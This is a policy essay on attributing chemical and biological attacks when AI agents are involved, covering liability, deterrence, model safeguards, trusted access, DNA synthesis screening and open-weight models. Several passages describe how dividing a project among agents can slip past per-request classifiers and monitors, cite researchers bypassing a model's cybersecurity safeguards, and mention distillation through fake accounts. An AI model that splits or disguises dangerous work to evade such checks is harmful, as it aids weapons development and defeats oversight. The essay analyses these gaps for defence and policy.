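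Chemical attacks are usually easier to investigate than biological ones because people fall ill within minutes or hours, close to the place of release. A disease usually takes days to appear, infected people may have travelled by then, and the outbreak may look natural. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological security, lists three things investigators need: early samples, a clear picture of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference data that can show whether someone engineered it. Without them, an outbreak's origin can remain uncertain for years. It took well over a decade to establish that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from an accident at a weapons plant, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

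### Chemical attacks in Syria

The most developed international system for naming attackers deals with chemical weapons in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, has a Fact-Finding Mission that determines whether they have been used. The mission has no mandate to assign blame, so in 2018 member states created a separate Investigation and Identification Team. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that they did so after Russia vetoed a joint OPCW-United Nations mission.

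In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama air base dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more. Investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. They examined satellite images, videos and the remains of the cylinder, and consulted outside laboratories and experts. They found no concrete information to support the former Syrian government's account.

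The finding came more than nine years after the attack. The team can't compel anyone to give evidence, and Syria did not cooperate with any of its investigations until after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Its conclusions rest on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The team can't convict anyone or make a final ruling that Syria broke the treaty, but it passes its findings to bodies that can take further action.

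An AI agent would probably have made little difference to this inquiry, because much of the case depended on how the weapon was delivered. Delivery also mattered in the team's inquiry into a 2015 attack on the town of Marea. Arab News reports that the team blamed Daesh, also known as Islamic State, after establishing that artillery had fired sulfur mustard from areas under the group's control. An agent might help someone make a chemical weapon, but someone still has to deliver it, and witnesses, fragments and flight paths can show who did.

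### Biological attacks and the United Nations

No equivalent of the OPCW exists for biological weapons. The only international way to investigate a suspected biological attack is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) manages. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any member state can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General may then send a team to establish the facts. The Mechanism has no permanent investigators, so it would draw on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated.

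Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say governments have invoked the Mechanism three times over chemical weapons and never over biological ones. UNODA's *3rd training course on ‘Biological Crime Scene Management’ held for UNSGM experts* describes a week in November 2025 when 15 experts trained in sampling and handling evidence, with help from Interpol. But a government might not let trained experts in. The World Health Organization largely failed to obtain early data and samples from China about the origin of COVID-19, and a government that feared blame for an attack would have even more reason to refuse.

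National investigators have more power, but their priorities conflict. Police want to preserve samples as evidence, while health officials want to share them quickly so that scientists can develop treatments.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes the seven-year investigation, which involved more than 10,000 interviews on six continents and help from 29 laboratories.

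At first, investigators didn't know whether they were looking for a government, a terrorist group or one person. They drew up lists of people who had scientific ability, access to the right strain of anthrax, links to the part of New Jersey where the letters were posted, or a possible motive. They examined more than 1,000 possible suspects and eventually ruled out nearly all of them.

In 2007, investigators used new genetic tests to trace the spores to a single flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. Few people had had access to it. After checking alibis, laboratory records and emails, they concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who maintained the flask, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so the case never went to trial.

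The same genetic work cleared Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the laboratory who had once had access to the strain but never to that flask. By then, the suspicion had already done him a lot of harm. Truthout reports that the attorney general had publicly called him a "person of interest", that he was under constant surveillance, and that he lost a university job in 2002.

Later reviews found the science less conclusive than the department had suggested. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it or rule out other sources. *Anthrax* (2014), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the genetic tests were generally valid but that the FBI had no common framework for developing them. CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's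 Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) gives a harsher impression than the report itself, though it quotes the auditors on a "key scientific gap" in understanding how the relevant mutations arise. Neither review decided whether Ivins was guilty, and the case against him also relied on ordinary detective work.

The National Research Council also found no scientific basis for estimating how skilled the attacker was. Making the powder could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. This matters for AI agents because one of the main fears about them is that investigators will no longer be able to narrow down suspects by skill.

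### More suspects and fewer witnesses

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes AI widening the range of people who might be able to make a biological weapon. If that happens, a list of a few hundred suspects might grow to many thousands.

The anthrax case suggests that spreading the skill to carry out an attack would hinder attribution less than one might expect. Access to the flask narrowed the list of suspects much more than ability did. Suppose that 1,000 people have the skill for an attack and 50 have access to the material, of whom 20 also have the skill. If AI agents gave the skill to everyone in the world, investigators would have 50 suspects instead of 20, which is still a manageable number.

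Narrowing down suspects by who had access to the material only works if few people have access. This method is most useful for nuclear weapons, because few states can produce fissile material, and it also helps with radiological sources that require a licence. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so knowing who had access to it helps much less in identifying who used it, and the investigators in Syria relied on other evidence.

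The loss of witnesses may be more serious. Much of what Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from scientists who defected. If each member of a programme had an independent 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, an invented figure used for illustration, the chance that at least one of 100 staff would do so is 87%. If AI agents replaced the 50 who worked at computers, the chance would fall to 64%. With a staff of ten, it would be 18%, but a programme that small would probably need machines to do most of its laboratory work as well. The people who remained would include those who had handled the weapon, whose evidence would be especially valuable.

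### Evidence that remains, and evidence that AI adds

An attacker who uses AI agents still leaves samples and victims, and still needs deliveries. Using the agents may also create digital evidence, such as a provider's logs. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists better biological attribution as a priority, along with checks on audit logs before a company makes synthetic DNA. If companies kept those logs, investigators might later be able to link a physical sample to a digital design and a customer.

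AI is also improving the laboratory side of attribution. Scientists who engineer an organism have preferred components and methods, which leave patterns in its DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a 2020 competition in which a machine-learning system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small circles of DNA that researchers often use. The system was still wrong nearly one time in five, so a match would be a lead rather than proof, and a wrong lead can do serious harm, as Hatfill's experience shows.

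Such a system can recognise only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and public collections contain little work from laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering these laboratories would require datasets 10 to 100 times larger. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for reference databases and for ways to mark and trace DNA sequences designed by AI tools. The United States does not yet have a working national system.

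Ordinary public health budgets could matter more than any of this. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court blocked some of the cuts. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that in a poorly monitored population, an engineered pathogen is hard to distinguish from a gap in the data. If doctors notice an outbreak late, investigators lose the early samples, whether or not an AI agent helped make the pathogen.

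No publicly known CBRN attack has involved AI agents, so nobody can measure whether they remove more evidence than they add. They probably add some when an attacker uses a hosted model, but probably leave investigators with less when a state runs its own models and needs fewer staff.

### Intent and liability

Once investigators identify the people behind an attack, a court must still decide what it can hold them responsible for. Criminal laws on weapons depend heavily on purpose. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to do so. An operator who gives an AI agent that goal has the necessary intent even if the AI agent chooses every step. Because current AI agents pursue goals that people set, as Rickli and Knappe point out, a court can treat the AI agent as the operator's tool.

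Written instructions to an agent could make intent easier to prove than it would be among conspirators who only talked. Intent is harder to prove if the instructions look legitimate. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists in the five biology cases it disclosed wanted to make a weapon, even though it had the logs. If an agent did something dangerous that its operator neither wanted nor expected, the operator would lack the intent that most weapons offences require, but might still face charges for recklessness or for breaking safety rules.

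The company that provides the model is unlikely to be guilty of a weapons offence, because helping with a crime generally requires at least knowing about it. A civil suit by victims is more likely. Under US negligence law, they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injury. Causation might be the hardest part to prove, since the operator's decisions and perhaps months of laboratory work would come between the model's output and the harm.

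Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe two ways a new law could make these claims clearer. The milder option follows SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan and test for catastrophic risks. Courts would have presumed that a developer who skipped these steps had been careless, unless it could show otherwise. The stricter option follows the law on wild animals, under which keepers must pay for the harm their animals cause, however careful the keepers were.

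Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the company was careless, but they would still have to prove that its product contributed to the attack. The damages from a pandemic could also far exceed what a company could pay. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues sensibly treat lawsuits as a backup to safety rules.

They would place the duty on developers of biological tools, because those developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. That makes sense when a project relies mainly on one tool. If an agent combines several tools, each developer may see only a small, harmless-looking part of the project, and the company hosting the agent's model may be better placed to notice the danger.

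### When a state is responsible

International law has separate rules for states, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main ones in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its armed forces or a government laboratory, even when they exceed their orders. It isn't normally responsible for private people unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or it later adopts their conduct as its own.

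The helicopter at Kafr Zeita belonged to the Syrian air force, so Syria would be responsible for the attack regardless of who ordered it. Who gave the order matters more for deciding which individuals to prosecute. When the OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017, its coordinator said that such attacks could only have followed orders from the senior military command, according to The Times of Israel.

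The legal test for holding a state responsible for a private group's actions is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming, training and financing the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control over the operations in which the abuses took place. By the same reasoning, a government that gave a private group a powerful AI system would not automatically be responsible for an attack the group carried out with it. But it could be responsible for providing the system, because a 2004 Security Council resolution forbids states to support private groups that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

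The articles deal with people and organisations, so they don't cover an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. A government would probably struggle to deny responsibility for an agent that its own laboratory chose to run, because it is already responsible for human staff who exceed their orders. It would be harder to hold a government responsible for a private contractor's agent, because that would require proof that the government had directed the work. Such proof often comes from payments, messages and people who heard the orders, and the use of agents might mean fewer such witnesses.

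### Why doubt weakens deterrence

The threat of punishment deters an attacker who expects to be caught. In the simplest model, an attack is worthwhile for a government if its benefit, *B*, is greater than the probability of blame, *q*, multiplied by the cost of punishment, *P*:

*B* > *q* × *P*

If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished, the threat of punishment deters the attack as long as the probability of blame is above 10%. If AI agents reduced that probability from 80% to 50%, the attack would still not be worthwhile. But doubt can also reduce the punishment. A victim that is only half sure who attacked may not dare to retaliate with full force, and its allies may refuse to help. If the punishment fell to 15, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, less than the gain of 10, and the attack would be worthwhile.

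Harder attribution is mainly a problem with states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes work by RAND analysts, who sorted possible attackers by how easy they are to stop and to deter. They found that state programmes are hard to block but easier to deter, while ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt but hard to deter. A government has territory and an economy to lose, so it has much more reason to fear identification than a group that wants credit for its attack or a person who expects to die in it.

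Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of the risk of being identified. A government that wrongly believed AI agents had made it untraceable might go ahead with an attack that investigators could easily solve. Partly for this reason, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to publicly demonstrate its forensic abilities before an attack happens.

Syria's record suggests that governments can blame and punish an attacker long before an international inquiry finishes, but that doing so may not prevent another attack. In April 2017 the United States blamed the Syrian government for a chemical attack and struck one of its air bases within days. A year later, a chemical attack on Douma killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States, Britain and France launched strikes within about a week, relying on their own intelligence. The OPCW team did not formally blame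 the Syrian air force until January 2023.

After a biological attack, good evidence might take much longer to arrive, and acting too early would be dangerous. Hatfill lost a job because of a mistaken accusation, but one between nuclear-armed states could start a war. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore combine attribution with early detection, treatments and faster recovery. The last three reduce what an attacker can hope to gain (*B* in the formula), so they can discourage an attack even if nobody would ever identify the attacker.

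## Whether safeguards hold when work is divided among agents

Most safeguards on AI models judge one request or answer at a time. They can miss a harmful purpose that is visible only across a whole project, because each step may look like ordinary science. Multi-agent systems make the problem worse because each agent may receive only the background its task needs. For example, an agent can draw a chart without being told what the data is for.

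Dividing the work does not hide it by itself. If all the agents call one company's model through one account, the company receives every piece of the project and could examine the pieces together. Suppose that one project in a million aims at a weapon, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from such a project as from an innocent one. If each request is independent evidence, the odds that a project aims at a weapon after *n* of these requests are:

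(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 2ⁿ

One request raises the odds to about 1 in 500,000, far too low to act on. Ten requests raise them to about 1 in 1,000, and twenty make them roughly even.

Real requests are not independent. A vaccine laboratory that studies a dangerous virus has a good reason to ask many worrying questions, so the tenth adds little evidence of bad intent to the first nine. This is partly why Anthropic couldn't tell what the scientists in its five biology cases intended. Looking at the whole project helps most when the requests have no innocent explanation, and much less when they come from a real laboratory.

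### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules about which content to allow, develops training data based on those rules, and trains its biology classifier on the data. When the classifier detects a restricted request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a weaker model.

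Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. The company's tests had shown that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". A finer filter was hard to build because medical work and weapons work overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Blocking nearly the whole subject let Anthropic release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a better filter.

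A broad filter works better than a narrow one when work is divided. It responds to the subject of a request, so it can work even when nobody knows the project's purpose. But planning, budgeting and general programming look much the same in every project, so a biology filter wouldn't stop them.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The 85% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier stops dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say what share it catches, so outsiders can't tell whether more now gets through.

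A user whose request triggers the filter may still get help, though of lower quality, because the request goes to Opus 5. That model is still capable, and it drafted a grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. Rerouting is a reasonable compromise for a student, but experts may be able to do a lot with a weaker model.

### Following a project over time

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI decided to treat it as having "High" capability in biology, a level at which it might meaningfully help novices cause severe biological harm. Teran writes in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that the company had no definitive evidence of this but took precautions anyway. OpenAI had concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months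 of repeated questions, so it designed its safeguards to look for patterns over time as well as stop individual requests.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up automated monitors to flag conversations about biology and check the answers. Human reviewers and other automated systems watched for violations, and the company could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. It also prepared to fix new weaknesses quickly. Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised the design but asked how quickly OpenAI would detect and stop a real attempt.

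Agents have since become much faster, so a project may no longer involve weeks of conversation. An agent that finishes in an hour still makes many calls to its model and leaves plenty of evidence, but a monitor has less time to react. Laboratory work has not sped up to the same extent. A company that notices a suspicious project a few days late may therefore still have time to alert the authorities before anyone makes anything, if it is willing to do so.

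The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots. A chatbot's warning signs are usually in a question or an answer, while an agent's may emerge from a combination of its tool calls, the code it runs and the data it opens. For riskier biological work, the Forum suggests additional authorisation, detailed logs and human review, though review will help only if reviewers have time to understand the whole project.

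Monitoring a project over weeks also requires someone to keep the records, which many businesses don't want an AI company to do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, announces a system that stores the data in the cloud under the customer's control. Anthropic can still detect and respond to misuse, but the customer does any human review by default. This should work well when one employee misuses a company's account, but it offers less protection if the people running the company are responsible, because they would be reviewing themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without Anthropic retaining their data.

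In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests of its models' behaviour provide less visibility into very long tasks and multi-agent settings. Those tests check for misconduct by the model, not by its users, but monitoring for either has to find a pattern spread across a lot of text and many agents. The claim that agents strain these safeguards is well reasoned, but the size of the effect is unknown because neither Teran's account of OpenAI's safeguards nor Anthropic's announcements report how often the safeguards catch harmful projects that agents have divided among themselves.

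### Checking who is asking

If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a company can check the person making it. Under an approach called trusted access, the company gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks change the starting odds in the calculation above, because a known hospital laboratory is much less likely than an anonymous account to want a weapon.

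Anthropic offers the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits on biology or cybersecurity and is for vetted users. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists with the US government. By September 2026, it had enrolled the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

OpenAI has opened its programme more widely. It announced a specialised biology model in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for it since 11 September. Another programme, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do.

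Vetting works badly against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the US Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed any such vetting, and so might the unwitting scientists in a state programme like Biopreparat. Companies still need to monitor approved users, though they may be tempted to watch them less closely once they have passed the checks.

These limits also restrict legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project but keeps researchers in biology and chemistry on the company's Opus models. On a help page, Anthropic describes the blocks on its stronger models as "intentionally broad".

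Anthropic's own test of Mythos 5.1 on protein design, an early step in developing many drugs, gives some idea of what researchers lose without access to the model. Two outside organisations tested the model's designs in the laboratory and found that nearly half attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A scientist without access would have to make and test several times as many designs to find the same number that work. The loss is also uneven, since a university outside the United States may study the same diseases but have to wait longer for the model.

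### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both.

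According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was concerned about cybersecurity. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier with almost all biology blocked, but Anthropic does not mention biology as a ground for the withdrawal.

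Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had good reason to present the problem as minor. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

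The controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Companies will have the same difficulty enforcing any rule that depends on who is using a model, including one meant to keep biological capabilities from hostile states, unless they verify their users beforehand.

Anthropic has since started drafting an industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic designed the scale for cybersecurity, but the first criterion is essentially uplift, so companies could adapt the scale for biology. An adapted version would need to count small gains across a project as well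 as large gains from a single answer.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order says. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Government testers might be better able than companies to judge weapons risks because they can use classified information. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose details of the testing framework, so the public can't tell whether the government's tests cover teams of agents.

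### Biological tools and their data

Developers can also build limits into the specialised tools that agents operate. The Frontier Model Forum says experiments that RAND published in July 2026 suggest that restrictions inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough on their own. The Forum therefore wants developers to coordinate safeguards across the model, the harness, the tool and the computers that run them.

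Another option is to restrict the data used to build the tools. According to Axios, Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on preventing AI-enabled attacks, worries more about openly available tools and data than about those that drug companies already keep private. Guerra proposes "tiered systems of access", in which legitimate scientists could still use the datasets most open to misuse. Restricting access could slow research, since much of modern biology depends on sharing data freely, and it wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

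Tools could also watermark what they produce. Google DeepMind has developed a prototype called SynthID Bio, which adds a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA manufacturer that detected the watermark would learn something about the design's origin. A missing watermark would prove nothing, because natural proteins and designs from other tools wouldn't have one.

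### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biological projects need synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, these companies check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order. The check doesn't depend on whether AI agents helped design the sequence, or how many did, so it still applies when an AI company knows nothing about the project.

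Many DNA screening systems compare orders with lists of known pathogens and toxins. CSIS warned in 2025 that these lists would become less useful as AI tools became able to design new sequences, and it recommended screening that also considers what a sequence does. The Frontier Model Forum reports that updated tools can detect some AI-altered sequences but will need continual improvement. DNA screening also does not address chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

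From 2024, a US federal framework asked researchers with government life-sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened their orders. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), notes that a May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

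NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements.

| | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Buyers | Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. |
| Suppliers | They must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. |
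| Benchtop synthesizers | These machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. |
| Penalties | Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. |

The biggest improvement is that NIST will test suppliers and screening systems instead of relying on the companies' assurances. Screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could connect a suspicious order with other evidence. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy.

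Three biosecurity specialists gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped it would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a manufacturer.

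Congress could extend screening to everyone. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The bill would require makers of synthetic genes to screen both orders and customers, according to Cotton's office in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

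Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates, former officials and executives of American DNA manufacturers. Their interests may explain some of this agreement, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. AI companies gain if other industries share the burden of prevention, and manufacturers that already pay for screening gain if their competitors must do the same.

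Screening in one country could also affect others. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the American market, many might screen everywhere, without any international treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would not have that incentive.

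### Automated laboratories and public health

Staff at an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers can also stop a digital plan from being physically carried out. They may know the customer, the materials and the procedure, which is more than an AI company usually knows. They might still know little about what the customer will do with the results, so they would need to ask about the wider project.

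In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-sciences research that also calls for monitoring dangers from AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on its principles, including that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" and that researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for assessing and reporting risks. The policy gives laboratories a reason to examine a whole project's purpose, which checks on individual requests can't assess. It depends on researchers reporting their own work honestly, so it is better suited to preventing recklessness than to stopping a secret weapons programme.

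If every earlier safeguard fails, doctors and public health officials may notice the victims. Disease surveillance works the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and whether or not an attacker used AI agents. Early warning could save many lives if vaccines and treatments follow quickly, though it can't prevent the first infections. It would help much less with a chemical attack, where victims may need treatment within minutes.

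AI could strengthen this stage of defence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends investing in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and the development of medicines. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI is paying for selected governments and developers to use GPT-Rosalind for early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. But better analysis will achieve little if budget cuts leave nobody to collect samples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat, which suggests that its weakness goes beyond a lack of AI.

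### What open-weight models take away

Several of these safeguards depend on a company hosting the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer doesn't receive their requests, so it can't pass a dangerous question to a weaker model, notice a pattern over several weeks, check the user's identity or close an account. Its main remaining protection is whatever it built into the model before release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can modify such models, which makes training them to refuse less dependable. The developer also can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

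Restrictions on hosted models are therefore a temporary protection, and their value depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. On RAND's plain questions about biological tools, open-weight models already did about as well as closed ones. In Anthropic's review of the Amazon findings on cybersecurity, one of the models that matched Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which releases open-weight models. This is another small warning, but it doesn't cover the harder tasks on which Fable 5 was ahead, and it isn't evidence about biology.

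People can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says that some groups do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that they could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos models in Anthropic's September report was a distillation case. Anthropic has since made Fable 5.1 harder to distill. One successful distillation could matter more than an ordinary jailbreak, because others could keep using the copied model after Anthropic closed the accounts.

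Universities and small companies benefit from open models because they can study them closely, adapt them cheaply and keep sensitive data on their own computers. Restricting all open models to prevent a rare kind of misuse would heavily burden people who have done nothing wrong. A narrower approach would be to test each model's biological and chemical abilities before release and withhold only the models that provide serious uplift. One government acting alone couldn't enforce this, since developers in other countries could publish comparable models.

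### Models, materials or deterrence

Few specialists think any one of these measures is enough, and specialists disagree about which deserves the most money and attention. CSIS treats AI-model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as the two critical points for intervention. Others put DNA first. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), a strategy from the pandemic-prevention organisation Sentinel Bio, describes synthetic DNA and RNA as an "outstanding" chokepoint.

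Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 show how much work remains on DNA screening. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Finally, it wants companies and governments to disclose little about which suppliers are lax, so that an attacker can't easily identify them. That is sensible, but it will make it harder for the public to judge whether screening works.

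Open-weight models don't weaken controls on materials the way they weaken a provider's safeguards, which is the best argument for concentrating on materials. The best argument for concentrating on models is that their safeguards can stop some attempts much earlier, including projects that need no synthetic DNA. Model safeguards also cover chemistry and planning, where DNA screening is irrelevant. For a chemical weapon, the relevant physical control is the one applied by the supplier of the ingredients.

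Neither approach does much about a government that has its own scientists, laboratories and computers, so Sherwood-Randall and colleagues emphasise deterrence and resilience. The Belfer Center's summary of their report says that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks, while remaining distinct from both. The comparison helps explain the dispute, because controls on scarce material have been central to limiting nuclear weapons, while cybersecurity specialists assume that some attacks will succeed and plan for recovery. Biology offers some material to control, but less than nuclear weapons do, so a sensible policy needs both controls and plans for recovery.

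Others want more emphasis on defence against disease, whatever its cause. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but, as 王 reports, wants more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These investments would be useful even if no terrorist ever used AI to make a weapon. They would also help however many AI agents an attacker used, but only after people had begun to fall ill.

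RAND's report offers the most convincing way to divide the effort because it starts from the attacker. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts defined six types of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with research nearly as advanced as America's, and proposed nine measures to cover them, relying on deterrence mainly for states. RAND considered only attacks at least ten times as severe as COVID-19, so its priorities may not suit smaller or chemical attacks.

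One of the nine measures deals directly with divided work. RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, since each may have evidence that looks insignificant on its own. A strange series of requests to a model would be more suspicious if the same organisation had also placed an unusual DNA order. But pooling would need strict rules about privacy and access, because most of the people whose records matched would be ordinary scientists.

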